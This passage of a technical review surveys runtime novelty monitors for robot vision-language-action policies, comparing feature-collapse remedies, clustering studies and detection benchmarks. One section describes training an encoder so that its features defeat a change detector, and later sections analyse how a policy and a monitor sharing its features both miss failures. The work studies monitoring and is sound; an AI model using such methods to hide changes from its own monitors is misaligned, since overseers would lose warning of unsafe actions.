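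Lin and colleagues tested π0.5 on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which the robot follows chains of five instructions. The policy completed 61.4% of chains after ordinary fine-tuning and 58.3% when they aligned all its image features. It completed 70.5% with the rank loss alone and 72.1% with the full method. A real arm moved blocks of a colour absent from training in 20 of 32 trials, up from 15. They measured success and the geometry of the features, but not detection.

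Effective rank, here computed with a slightly different formula, rose from 8.4 to 58.8 on CALVIN. This mainly confirms that the optimization worked, since the loss rewards rank directly. Higher rank does not always mean more information. If two directions carry 99% and 1% of the variance, the effective rank is 1.06, and stretching the weaker direction tenfold raises it to almost 2. An unregularized Mahalanobis score would not change, because it divides out the stretch. A nearest-neighbour score might improve, since the weaker direction would contribute more to distances. Neither score could recover a signal that the encoder had erased.

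An engineer can also protect pretrained features from the action loss by freezing the backbone or by blocking the gradient where the action network reads from it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models*, froze both the backbone and the action network of a π0.5 policy that already worked well. They trained only new modules to match VGGT's geometric features and predict how the scene will change. Over 10,030 simulated episodes with various disturbances, success rose from 84.45% to 86.21%. They too measured only success. Freezing the backbone leaves its features, and any novelty score computed from them, unchanged. But their starting policy had already gone through robot fine-tuning, so freezing could not restore what that stage had removed. Kachaev and colleagues' near-total failure with a frozen visual encoder shows that whether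 this approach works also depends on where training starts and what else can adapt.

### Novelty that the extra loss does not reward

The main objection to all these methods is that an auxiliary loss preserves the information it rewards but doesn't guarantee that the encoder will respond to other kinds of novelty. In a linear encoder $z = Ax$, if every training input is orthogonal to a direction $v$, neither the task loss nor an auxiliary loss on the features can strengthen the encoder's response to $v$, and weight decay keeps shrinking it. In this model, auxiliary losses preserve information about things that vary in the demonstrations without affecting the action, such as a flickering lamp, but they don't help with an object that never appears there, such as a spatula.

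Deep networks are less limited, because they reuse the same filters for many objects. An encoder that must represent the edges and colours of towels, tables and grippers will probably respond to those of a spatula as well. Yang and colleagues observed such transfer when their students got better at detecting images unlike any they had trained on. Kachaev and colleagues found gains for only some concepts when they repeated the carrot test with the aligned policy. Success rose from 69% to 82% for colours and from 40% to 48% for shapes, but stayed near 28% for traffic signs and fell from 32% to 27% for weather symbols. They suspect that their robot data were too narrow to restore rarer concepts.

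Lin and colleagues' alignment loss subtracts the average over an image's patches before comparing student with teacher, so it gives little reward for representing a change that affects every patch alike, as dimmer lighting might. Keller and colleagues' monitor averages the patches of each camera image, so it keeps only the part that this loss removes. Lin and colleagues' rank term might partly compensate, but a policy trained with their method could still have richer features and a monitor no better at detecting dimmer lighting.

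Most auxiliary losses need no action labels, so an engineer can also compute them on images from outside the demonstrations, such as photographs of other kitchens or of the same table with unrelated objects on it. In the linear model, this gives $v$ a gradient if some image varies along it. The protection then covers the kinds of variation in the added images. To find out whether it extends further, the engineer has to test the monitor on changes that appear in neither the demonstrations nor the added images.

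## The case for letting a policy discard what does not affect its actions

Distance constraints and auxiliary losses are both attempts to stop an encoder from losing information. But a robot that learned to fold towels on a white table should also fold them on a green one, and an encoder that discards the table's colour makes this easy. Let $o$ be the scene with the white table and $o'$ the same scene with the green one. If $f(o') = f(o)$, the policy computes the same action for both:

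$$g(f(o')) = g(f(o)).$$

If that action is right for the white table, it is also right for the green one, even though no demonstration showed a green table. A monitor that uses the features raises no alarm, and the engineer wants none, because an alarm would stop a robot that was about to succeed. This harmless case is still feature collapse under van Amersfoort and colleagues' definition.

The equation also holds when $o'$ shows a hot iron on the towel. The right action is now different, but the policy still folds the towel over the iron, and the monitor still raises no alarm. The case for accepting collapse therefore depends on training that makes the encoder discard information about table colour but keep information about irons.

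### Features that cluster by what the robot has to do

Qi, Yin and Yang (2024), in *Control-Oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation*, looked for neural collapse in behaviour-cloned policies and found features organised around the task. Their main task was planar pushing, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block across a flat surface until it covers a target outline. The task has no classes, so they defined eight based on the target's pose relative to the block in each image. The pose consists of two offsets $x$ and $y$ and a rotation $\theta$, and each combination of their signs is a class. One class, for example, contains every image in which the block has to move southwest and turn anticlockwise.

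Their main measure of clustering compares the spread within two classes to the distance between them:

$$\text{CDNV}_{c,c'} = \frac{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_{c'}^2}{2\,\lVert \mu_c - \mu_{c'}\rVert^2}.$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the mean of the features in class $c$, and $\sigma_c^2$ is their average squared distance from it. If the spread in each class is a fifth of the distance between the means, the measure is 0.04. Qi and colleagues average it over all pairs of classes. They also subtract the overall mean from each class mean, then measure how much the resulting vectors vary in length and how much the angles between them vary. All three numbers are zero under complete neural collapse.

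The policies had a ResNet or DINOv2 encoder, followed by a diffusion model or a recurrent network that generated the actions. When Qi and colleagues trained them on 500 human demonstrations, all three measures fell during training. The same happened when a simulated arm learned to stack blocks from 1,000 demonstrations. In Lunar Lander, a simple game with four possible actions, the features clustered by action. Clustering did not guarantee a good policy, because the policies with a recurrent network pushed the block badly even though their features clustered in a similar way.

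When Qi and colleagues grouped the training examples by the similarity of the expert's actions instead of by pose, the spread within groups grew relative to the distance between them. The encoder's features therefore seem to reflect where the block has to go more than the movements that take it there. Finer divisions into 64 and 216 pose classes also produced clusters, but weaker ones. The encoder must keep some of this finer information, because the robot needs to know how far to push as well as in which direction.

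These measurements support the idea that behaviour cloning reorganises features for control, and so do experiments with a frozen encoder. With a frozen ResNet pretrained on photographs, the policy covered 30.2% of the target on average, about the same as with a frozen random network. Fine-tuning the pretrained ResNet raised this to 62.8%. Qi and colleagues suggest that the pretrained features group images by categories such as dogs and cats, and that fine-tuning regroups them by pose.

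But they measured clustering only on images from domains the policy had trained on, so it is unclear where the encoder would place features from an unfamiliar table. In one experiment that hints at the answer, they trained a policy on five versions of the pushing task in turn, with different block colours, shapes and distracting objects. Each time, performance rose on the new version and dropped on the old one, where the clusters loosened or stopped tightening. Forgetting an old scene is different from failing in a new one, but a policy that had learned to ignore colour and clutter should have forgotten less.

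### Training the encoder to cluster

With only 100 demonstrations, the clusters were weaker and the policies performed worse. Qi and colleagues therefore pretrained the encoder to minimise the three measures directly. The loss was 0.1 times the average CDNV plus 10 times the sum of the other two measures. After 50 epochs, they trained the encoder and action generator together on the demonstrations for another 50. They trained the baseline on the demonstrations for all 100 epochs.

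The table gives the average share of the target that the block covered at test time, for blocks in the shapes of four different letters. One kind of ResNet pretraining defines the pose classes by the block's remaining distance to the target, and the other defines them by how the expert's next push moves the block.

| Encoder | Pretraining for clusters | R | O | B | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | None | 0.202 | 0.423 | 0.385 | 0.241 |
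| ResNet | Distance to target | 0.360 | 0.720 | 0.504 | 0.347 |
| ResNet | Next push | 0.378 | 0.769 | 0.488 | 0.351 |
| DINOv2 | None | 0.190 | 0.375 | 0.246 | 0.194 |
| DINOv2 | Yes | 0.211 | 0.460 | 0.247 | 0.247 |

Qi and colleagues report ResNet gains of 10% to 35%, meaning percentage points of coverage. Relative to the baseline, coverage rose by 27% to 87%. The gains with DINOv2 were much smaller, from almost nothing on the B to 8.6 points on the O.

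They repeated the comparison with a real arm, an overhead camera and ten starting positions absent from the demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations, which took about ten hours to collect, the pretrained policy succeeded in 8 of 10 trials and the baseline in 5. With 50 demonstrations, the counts were 4 and 2. They then added 11 distracting objects and two well-known paintings to the workspace and collected 200 demonstrations there. In this setting, the pretrained policy succeeded in 9 trials and the baseline in 6. Ten trials are too few to measure any one difference well, but the pretrained policy did better in all three comparisons.

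The experiment cannot show that clustering caused the improvement. The pretraining loss needs the block's true pose in every image, and the baseline never receives this information. On the real robot, Qi and colleagues obtained the pose by attaching a printed marker to the underside of the block. An encoder pretrained only to predict the pose might have improved as much, with no pressure to form tight clusters. The need for true poses also limits the method, as Qi and colleagues acknowledge, because a towel has no single pose to measure.

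The clutter was present in both the demonstrations and the tests, so even the most realistic trial does not show what happens when clutter appears for the first time.

### Training an encoder to hide a change

Majumdar (2025), in *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, goes further and trains the encoder to hide changes in the surroundings. Robot demonstrations are usually collected over days or months, while the lighting shifts and people replace the furniture. A detector that processes the recordings in order can detect these changes, so Majumdar trains the encoder to produce features in which the detector finds no change. The hope is that the policy will then also ignore larger changes of the same kind. The method needs no images from the new surroundings and no labels for when conditions changed.

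The detector works with nearest-neighbour distances. After $t$ demonstrations, it finds each feature vector's distance to its nearest neighbour among the others, and then computes the share of these distances that are smaller than the newest one:

$$\alpha_i = \min_{j\le t,\; j\neq i} d(z_i, z_j), \qquad p_t = \frac{\#\{i \le t : \alpha_i < \alpha_t\}}{t},$$

with ties broken at random. The distance $d$ depends on the angle between two feature vectors. If nothing has changed, $p_t$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. When someone swaps the table, the next few images have no close neighbours, and $p_t$ bunches up near 1.

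The detector accumulates this evidence by tracking the capital $S_t$ of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and bets, at fair odds, that the $p$-values are not uniform. Suppose the gambler always stakes half the capital on $p_t$ exceeding 0.5. A win multiplies the capital by 1.5 and a loss halves it, so the expected capital stays the same when nothing changes. Eight wins in a row turn 1 into 25.6. A process like this is called a conformal martingale. Without a change, the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so an alarm set at 20 has at most that probability of being triggered falsely.

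Training adds the capital to the task loss $\ell$:

$$\mathcal L = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell\big(g(f(o_t)), a_t\big) + \lambda\,\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tilde S_t .$$

Minimums and rankings have no useful gradients, so $\tilde S_t$ replaces them with smooth approximations. The detector uses the same kind of distance as a nearest-neighbour novelty score, so this loss trains the encoder to defeat a monitor based on that score. The loss is nearly the opposite of the auxiliary objectives that reward rich features.

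Majumdar tested the idea on a simulated arm that picks up a red block and places it in a bowl. The training set had 100 demonstrations for each of three combinations of table and bowl colour, all mixtures of blue and green. The test table was much greener, with a green level of 0.9 out of 1, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 in training. One network chose where to pick and another chose where to place. Majumdar applied the extra loss only to the placing network, because the colour changes did not affect the picking network, which only had to find a red block. Ordinary behaviour cloning was almost perfect in the training colours and much worse in the new ones, while the policy trained with the extra loss remained reliable.

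Smaller tests show that training can make the encoder merge inputs that differ only in an irrelevant feature. In one, a network had to classify handwritten digits as low or high when their colour was a misleading clue. Ordinary training produced features in two clusters, one for each colour. When the network was trained with the detector, red and green copies of the same digit landed at almost the same point in a two-dimensional plot of the features. Its accuracy with the colour clue reversed was close to that of a method given the exact points at which the training data changed.

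However, the method can be fragile. In another test, inputs had one reliable coordinate and one misleading one, and ignoring the misleading one completely would give a success rate of 0.75. Majumdar reports a rate close to this in the main comparison. In a separate sweep of settings, success rates averaged over five training runs ranged from 0.51 to 0.72, and the weight $\lambda$ used in the main comparison gave 0.63. Guessing gives 0.5.

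### The ordinary features still revealed the colour

One of Majumdar's measurements is evidence that ordinary training does not by itself discard what the robot doesn't need. The detector's capital jumped soon after the first change of colour, both on the raw images and on the features of the ordinary behaviour-cloned policy. Those features still carried the colours, even though the colours had no bearing on where the block belonged. Only the policy trained against the detector produced features that hid the change.

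This is encouraging for monitoring an ordinary policy. In this experiment, that policy did badly on the greener table, but its encoder kept the colour, which is the kind of information a monitor would need to give a warning. The policy whose features did not reveal the colour could manage without supervision.

The measurement is limited as evidence about runtime monitors. The detector pools many observations, so it can detect a change that would be too faint for a score based on a single image. The colours also varied during training, so the result doesn't show that ordinary features would reveal an object that appeared in no demonstration, such as a spatula.

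### Whether novelty in features predicts failure better

A more modest argument is that the policy can be trained as usual and monitored using whatever information remains in its features. Römer and colleagues argue that novelty in these features predicts failure better than novelty in raw observations, because training the encoder together with the policy filters out details that don't affect the task. A monitor that reads raw images would raise alarms at harmless changes of scenery.

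Their novelty score uses random network distillation. A frozen network with random weights maps the policy's features to an arbitrary output, and a second network is trained to predict that output on successful rollouts. The second network's error tends to be larger on unfamiliar features because it wasn't trained on them. In their simulated tasks, the score was on average clearly lower in unfamiliar scenes where the policy succeeded than in familiar scenes where it failed, which is the ordering a failure predictor needs.

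The direct comparison with raw images provides limited evidence. Römer and colleagues tried the same method on images and report that the policy's features "performed significantly better", but they give no figures. The two inputs also differ in size, not only in how much irrelevant detail they contain. In the rope-tying task, a raw image has 230,400 numbers and the feature vector has 512, and the predictor was trained on only ten successful rollouts. With so little data, a detector could do badly on images just because they are large.

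Even in feature space, much of the novelty was harmless, so the encoder had evidently not filtered out everything the policy could cope with. Averaged over five tasks, the feature score alone caught 89% of failures but also flagged 55% of successful rollouts. Raising an alarm only when the actions were also uncertain lowered the false alarm rate to 35% and still caught 92% of failures, with thresholds and time windows tuned separately for each version.

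*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* makes the same argument in stronger terms. It says that training compresses "what can be ignored", so the policy will probably mishandle a state that lies far from the training data in feature space. But its monitor uses an encoder that takes in the robot's own posture, a list of 17 numbers that includes joint positions, not the camera images. The study doesn't compare distances between features with distances between joint positions, or test whether the monitor's score predicts individual failures.

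It used the score to investigate a drop in performance. After one round of learning from its own attempts, the shop robot restocked a bag of crisps in 21 of 50 trials, and after another round in only 11. The score showed that the refined policies had moved into states that the human demonstrations covered poorly. However, the robot's recorded attempts, which the refined policies had also trained on, did cover those states. The policy's failure in states covered by its training data is less surprising given that 75 of the 116 recorded attempts were failures.

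Wang, Loo and Hsu come closer to a proper ablation. Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025), in *InFeR*, retrained navigation policies to keep only the information in an image that helps predict the action. They maximise

$$I(A;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;O),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, $O$ the observation, $Z$ the features, $A$ the action, and $\beta$ the price of each bit that the features retain. In practice, the encoder outputs a mean $m_k$ and a variance $v_k$ for each feature, and training penalises their divergence from a standard Gaussian:

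$$\tfrac12 \sum_k \big(m_k^2 + v_k - 1 - \ln v_k\big).$$

The same quantity serves as the novelty score at run time. An input that pushes one mean to 3 adds 4.5 to it.

Wang and colleagues tested detection on 180 recorded drives, half of which ended in a blacked-out camera, a blocked path or a sudden obstacle. In the most informative comparison, they trained one network to compress and reconstruct images without access to actions. They then used the same weights to score novelty in two ways, and the score on the compressed features beat the reconstruction error in pixels. Detection can therefore work better in a compact feature space than in pixels, even if the features were learned without information about the robot's actions.

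Training on actions made less difference. Wang and colleagues say that methods trained only on images were about as good at detection, although learning from actions helped to locate the cause. When faced with a closed door, for example, the action-trained policy highlighted the door, while the image-only network highlighted textures on the floor. Their best detector was an action-trained policy, but it also had a memory of earlier images, which they think explains why it did better than their other policy.

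So the ablations suggest that compact features work better than pixels, but they give little evidence about whether a policy's features work better than equally compact ones from another source. *DistAL* found that general-purpose SigLIP features were the best predictors of VLA failure, which suggests that a policy's own features may not be better. A fairer test would compare a policy's features with similarly sized features from a general encoder, on unfamiliar scenes that include both successes and failures.

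### When the policy and its monitor miss the same thing

The main danger of invariance is that a few variations don't determine how far it should extend. A policy trained on three table colours could learn to ignore blue and green, the table's colour in general, or everything except the block and the bowl. Any of these would hide the colour changes from Majumdar's detector. The last would also hide a person's hand resting on the table, so the policy could swing the block into the hand while a monitor using the same features classified the scene as ordinary.

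Majumdar describes several ways the method can fail, which affect a monitor differently. An encoder that learned to ignore blue and green may still respond to red. The policy might then fail on a red table, but its features would change, so a monitor could give a warning. Majumdar also notes that a change in the features might go undetected by one detector but not by a stronger one. The policy would then be less robust than it seemed during training, but a better novelty score could still pick up the change. Some tasks may also have a stable rule for choosing the action but no encoding that hides the change in the training data, and Majumdar recommends other methods for those.

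A subtler example is more dangerous. Suppose the training tables are mostly green and the bowls mostly blue, with slightly different shades in each half of the demonstrations. An encoder could make the two halves look alike by treating anything with little green and plenty of blue as a bowl. If the robot then encounters a blue table with a green bowl, it mistakes the table for the bowl. Each patch of the image has familiar features with the wrong meaning, so a score computed one patch at a time would not detect the error. A monitor that compares features across the whole image might detect that the "bowl" fills most of it.

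Majumdar offers some theory in support of the method. If a detector receives only the success or failure of each attempt, and the failure rate rises from 2% to 20%, an ideal detector with a 1% false-alarm probability needs roughly 15 attempts to detect the change. If a good detector takes far longer than that, the failure rate can't have changed much. But this reasoning compares training with deployment, and the engineer has only the training data. A policy that memorises its demonstrations makes no errors on them, so a detector that receives only those errors finds no change, whatever happens later. Majumdar therefore advises collecting demonstrations that vary in as many relevant ways as possible, even if each variation is small. That helps the policy generalise, but the encoder also learns to discard each added variation.

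When a policy and its monitor share an encoder, they fail on the same scenes. Suppose the policy fails in 5% of unfamiliar scenes because its encoder merges them with familiar scenes that need a different action. A monitor with its own encoder that misses 10% of those failures would leave 0.5% of unfamiliar scenes as undetected failures. A monitor that uses the merged features flags the failures no more often than it flags familiar scenes, so with a 5% false-alarm rate it would leave 4.75%.

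Adding a check on the policy's actions doesn't solve this. If two scenes have identical features, the policy draws its actions from the same distribution in both, so the uncertainty score that Römer and colleagues compute from sampled actions is also the same. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, a feature that carries no information about the image has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and contributes nothing to the novelty score, so an obstacle that the encoder ignores doesn't raise the score.

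Sometimes a difference that was not visible in the first image becomes visible through the consequences of the robot's actions. In the rope-tying task, Römer and colleagues twisted the rope about its own axis, which changed how it bent. The first images did not show this, so a monitor reading raw pixels would also have missed it. A monitor could detect the difference only after the robot had laid one end on the table and the rope sprang back towards its earlier shape. An alarm at that stage may be good enough for a rope, but it comes too late for a hand in the robot's path.

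Wang and colleagues object that detectors outside the policy often raise needless alarms and may miss the situations in which a particular policy fails. An engineer can run one detector on a general image encoder and another on the policy's own features, then look at the scenes that only the first flags as unfamiliar. In those scenes the policy may have discarded a difference, and supervised trials can show whether it was irrelevant to the task, like a tablecloth, or relevant, like an iron.

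## The case for leaving the policy unchanged and scoring the features it has

An engineer can add either of those detectors to a policy that is already trained and tested. Weight constraints and auxiliary losses act during training, so they can't be added afterward without retraining. Keller and colleagues considered using spectral normalization to make SmolVLA's features preserve distances better, but decided against it because it would have changed the policy and required retraining. Their scores don't change the policy's actions.

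Methods that score an unchanged policy's features have to assume that those features still separate unfamiliar observations from familiar ones, though nothing in the policy's training enforces this. The assumption may still hold, because training often weakens signs of novelty without erasing them. A policy also computes features at many points, and some may preserve a signal that others lose.

### Ten scores from one policy

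Keller and colleagues tested this on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long household tasks for a simulated robot arm. They trained SmolVLA on 379 demonstrations and stored the features of every tenth frame, about 10,000 observations in all.

They standardize each feature to mean 0 and variance 1, and reduce the longer feature vectors to the 512 principal components with the most variance. They then whiten the result, which means rescaling it so that all directions vary by roughly the same amount. Whitening requires a covariance matrix, and they blend the measured one, $\hat\Sigma$, with a multiple of the identity:

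$$\hat\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\hat\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}\hat\Sigma}{d}\,I ,$$

where $d$ is the number of features and a standard formula chooses $\alpha$ from the data. Like the constant $\lambda$ in the Mahalanobis score, this blending can suppress faint signals.

The score is the Gaussian-process variance, computed on the whitened features. Two of the ten scores cover the whole policy. The backbone score uses the 2,888 numbers described earlier, eight of which are the robot's state values. The action score uses the 480 numbers from the action expert at the ninth of its ten refinement steps. For scoring, the action expert always starts from the same random noise, so a given observation always gets the same score.

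The other eight scores cover one input each. The workspace camera, the wrist camera, the instruction and the robot's state each have a raw score, computed before the transformer mixes these inputs, and a mixed score, computed afterwards.

The main point of comparison is a two-policy ensemble from Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*. SmolVLA's action expert turns noise into actions by following a velocity field $u_s$, which gives the direction and speed of change at each stage $s$, from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished actions). For two policies with action distributions $p^1$ and $p^2$, they prove that

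$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^1 \,\Vert\, p^2) = \int_0^1 \frac{s}{1-s}\; \mathbb E\,\lVert u^1_s - u^2_s\rVert^2 \, ds ,$$

where the average is over partly refined actions from the first policy. The ensemble score estimates this divergence from the two trained networks. A high value means that the demonstrations left the right action open, so the two policies settled on different ones.

An ensemble can still miss a collapsed scene. If both encoders map a new scene to the same features as a familiar one, both policies will agree on the actions they learned for the familiar scene. Römer and colleagues fine-tune both members from one pretrained policy on the same demonstrations, so they may well share such errors.

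### Seventeen changes to the starting scene

Keller and colleagues took 25 starting scenes from each task and applied 17 kinds of change to the images, the instruction, the objects or the robot. They measured how well each score separated changed scenes from unchanged ones in the same task. The mean AUROC was 0.86 for the action score, 0.81 for the backbone score and 0.80 for the ensemble. They ran the ensemble on only ten scenes per task because it takes a lot of compute. The table shows 11 of the changes.

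| Change | Raw workspace camera | Raw wrist camera | Raw instruction | Raw state | Backbone score | Action score | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One typo in the instruction | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Light at 40% | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Image noise | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Workspace camera moved | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
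| Target 75% hidden from workspace camera | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| New table texture | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Target moved 10 cm | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Target rotated 90° | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Arm joints offset | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Reported gripper position off by 3 cm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
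| Instruction names absent objects | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The raw wrist-camera score beat both whole-policy scores on dim light, image noise, a new table texture and a displaced target, although the whole-policy scores also use the wrist image. Combining inputs can hide a signal even if no information is lost. With $d$ whitened Gaussian features, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a familiar input averages $d$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. Shifting one feature by three standard deviations adds 9 to the squared distance on average. With eight features, the squared distance has a standard deviation of 4 and the shift gives an AUROC of about 0.87, but with 512 features the standard deviation is 32 and the AUROC is only about 0.58.

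When the changes happened mid-task, the mean AUROCs were 0.80 for the backbone score, 0.79 for the action score and 0.76 for the ensemble. When the wrist image froze, the raw wrist score was near chance, at 0.48, because a frame from an ordinary moment looks familiar. The whole-policy scores reached 0.65 and 0.67, probably because the old frame no longer matched the other inputs.

Adding "do not" to the instruction had a more worrying effect. The raw instruction score detected the change perfectly, but the backbone score reached 0.83, the action score 0.78 and the ensemble only 0.63. These results would make sense if the policy largely ignored the word "not". Negating the instruction should change the robot's behavior considerably, yet the features nearest its actions detect the change least well.

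All these results come from one architecture, one simulator and three training runs. Keller and colleagues also chose the settings of their scores informally, keeping variants that performed well in early experiments. They did not test a nearest-neighbour or Mahalanobis score on the same features, so it is unclear whether the Gaussian process works better than a simpler distance score.

### The gripper error and the mismatched instruction

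The false gripper position is the clearest miss in the table. Keller and colleagues note that feature collapse, averaging and dimension reduction can all hide relevant differences, but they don't say which caused this miss.

The way the backbone score is built rules out two of the three possibilities. The eight state values go directly into its 2,888 numbers, without passing through the backbone or being averaged. The error is therefore fully present before the numbers are reduced to 512 components, so a later step must have hidden it.

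Principal component analysis could do this because the cameras also show where the gripper is. Suppose the reported position and 99 image features all rise and fall together, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their shared component has a standard deviation of 10. If the reported position alone shifts by 3, this component moves by 0.3, or 0.03 of its standard deviation. Almost all of the shift lies in directions where the reported position doesn't match the image features. The demonstrations vary little in those directions, so the analysis may discard them. Even if it keeps them, ordinary variation in the other components can hide the shift, as in the earlier calculation with 512 features.

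The mixed state score of 0.69 and the action score of 0.62 are harder to interpret because both depend on features that have passed through the network, so partial collapse could have contributed. The images show the arm, so the policy may have learned to give the reported position little weight. But the mixed state vector also responds to the images and the instruction, and normal variation in those could just as well have hidden the error.

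The instruction that names absent objects produces the opposite pattern. The robot has seen both the instruction and the scene in training, but never together, so every raw score was at chance. A monitor that checks each input separately could not detect this mismatch, however good its encoder. After mixing, the camera scores barely changed, at 0.54 and 0.56, while the instruction score rose to 0.81 and the state score to 0.99.

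An engineer who wants to catch both problems can run the four raw scores alongside a whole-policy score. Setting the false-alarm rate of each of the five scores to 1% would keep the overall rate at or below 5%, but would make each score less sensitive. A finite conformal threshold also needs at least 99 successful rollouts at 1%, compared with 19 at 5%.

### Telling collapse from poor pooling

If a novelty score misses a spatula, an engineer can investigate why by editing the spatula into a recorded image, passing the original and edited versions through the encoder, and subtracting one set of feature vectors from the other. If every difference is zero, the features carry no information about the spatula. Both versions come from the same recording because two separate photographs would also differ in sensor noise.

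If some differences remain, the next step is to train a simple classifier on the frozen features to tell scenes with a spatula from scenes without one. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) uses a similar probe to check whether a policy's frozen features contain information about actions that generalizes to held-out episodes. If the classifier succeeds on new scenes, the features still contain information about the spatula. A novelty score might still miss it, because the classifier is trained to pick out this difference and can amplify it even when it is very small compared with ordinary variation.

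The engineer can then compute the same novelty score on the individual vectors, their average, the principal components, and the whitened features in turn. If AUROC drops sharply from one stage to the next, the step between them hides the signal.

Averaging is a plausible reason for missing small objects. SmolVLA represents each camera image with 64 vectors (Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025). If a spatula moves one vector by five standard deviations, the average moves by 5/64 of a standard deviation, or about 0.08. If the vectors vary independently from scene to scene, the average's standard deviation is 1/8 of a single vector's, so the shift is about 0.6 of the average's standard deviation. If they all vary together, as they might when the lighting changes, the average varies as much as a single vector does, and the shift is only about 0.08 standard deviations.

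Scoring each vector separately avoids this loss but takes more memory and computation. With 10,000 stored observations, a single camera would supply 640,000 vectors. An exact Gaussian process would then need a kernel matrix of about 1.6 terabytes at 32-bit precision, while a nearest-neighbour search doesn't need a kernel matrix.

The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of features. Xu and colleagues compared two scores that use the same image features and robot state. A learned density score ranked among the top three of nine methods in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons, while distance to the nearest of 64 cluster centres did so in only 3. However, the learned scores sometimes relied on simple facts such as whether the gripper was open and made little use of the visual features.

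Even if a loss inside the encoder is confirmed, robot training may not have caused it. Shukor and colleagues trained only SmolVLA's action expert and kept its vision-language backbone frozen. In a policy trained this way, any collapse in the backbone's visual features must come from pretraining. Keller and colleagues don't say whether they also froze the backbone. If they did, the good results of their camera scores are weak evidence that such scores would work for policies whose visual features changed during robot training.

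They also did not train a distance-preserving version of SmolVLA, so their experiments can't show what they gave up by rejecting spectral normalization. A constrained encoder would probably not have fixed the 3 cm error for the backbone score, because the original encoder had not removed it. The rotated target is a better test, because even the raw wrist-camera score reached only 0.71 there, and either the encoder or the averaging could be responsible.

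### From unfamiliar scenes to failing policies

A monitor is more useful if its score also indicates where the policy will fail. In a separate experiment, Keller and colleagues correlated each task's average score with the policy's success rate. The rank correlation, with its sign reversed so that higher is better, was 0.77 for the backbone score and 0.75 for both the action score and the ensemble.

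Simply counting the demonstrations for each task did better, with a correlation of 0.82. Before the policy received extra demonstrations, its training data covered only three of the ten tasks, and it failed almost every time on the other seven. A high correlation therefore shows mainly that a score identifies tasks the policy never learned. This is still useful for a deployed robot, which may face unanticipated tasks where counting demonstrations isn't possible.

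Within tasks, the scores predicted failure only weakly. After ten rounds of extra demonstrations, the AUROC for failure was 0.61 for the action score, 0.57 for the backbone score and 0.55 for the ensemble. Chance limits how well any score can do here, because 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated runs of the same starting scene. The AUROCs rose to 0.79, 0.76 and 0.75 on deliberately changed scenes.

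The scores also helped to choose which demonstrations to collect. After 75 requests, the policy succeeded in 65.7% of trials when the backbone score guided the requests, 61.9% when the ensemble did, and 54.7% when they were random. Part of the advantage may come from avoiding repeats. Observations already stored score near zero, so requests guided by the backbone score never repeated a demonstration, whereas those guided by the ensemble yielded only 69.3 new demonstrations on average.

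Other studies give mixed results on how well features predict failure. *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) used a Mahalanobis distance on hidden states just before the final action prediction. On one set of simulated tasks, its AUROC for failure was 0.92 for the VLA π0 and 0.86 for OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA. On a real arm running π0, the AUROC was 0.91. When the arm approached the edge of its workspace, the robot's own protective stop ended all 20 trials run without a monitor based on this distance. With the monitor running, it halted 16 of 20 trials before the protective stop. But on another set of simulated tasks, which tested spatial arrangements, the AUROC for π0 was only about 0.56 to 0.58.

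In the 2026 study by Römer and colleagues, the ensemble flagged harmless novelty less often than feature-based detectors did. It left 81% of successful rollouts unflagged, compared with 58% and 54% for two detectors trained on the policy's features. The tests included real scenes with fruit or a pan added to the background, in which the robot sometimes still succeeded.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *ActProbe* that a policy's internal features mix the appearance of the scene with the policy's behaviour. In the first quarter of each rollout, a nearest-neighbour score on hidden states predicted failure with AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.72, depending on the policy and tasks. Their detector, which uses only the size of the actions and their consistency over time, reached 0.70 to 0.83. However, it learns from labelled failures, so the choice of signal may not explain all of the difference. The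 detector would also give no early warning if a robot smoothly folded a towel over a hot iron, because the actions would look normal.

### What the scores cost to run

The backbone score takes little extra computing because the policy already computes its features to act. In the experiments by Keller and colleagues, scoring 500 starting scenes on a graphics processor took 0.8 minutes with the backbone score, 8.9 minutes with the action score and 38.8 minutes with the ensemble. Over 15 rounds of collecting demonstrations, the backbone score added about 15 minutes of computing, while the ensemble added about 15 hours, including the initial training of the second policy.

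A runtime monitor can narrow this gap. Römer and colleagues reduced their ensemble to a single comparison per decision, which added 32 milliseconds to the policy's 170. This version's detection rates on failures and successes averaged 70%, compared with 73% for the fuller version. Replacing the second policy with a copy that had random noise added to its weights gave 68% and required no further training. Engineers with limited computing power therefore have reasonable alternatives to feature scores.

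### A separate encoder for the monitor

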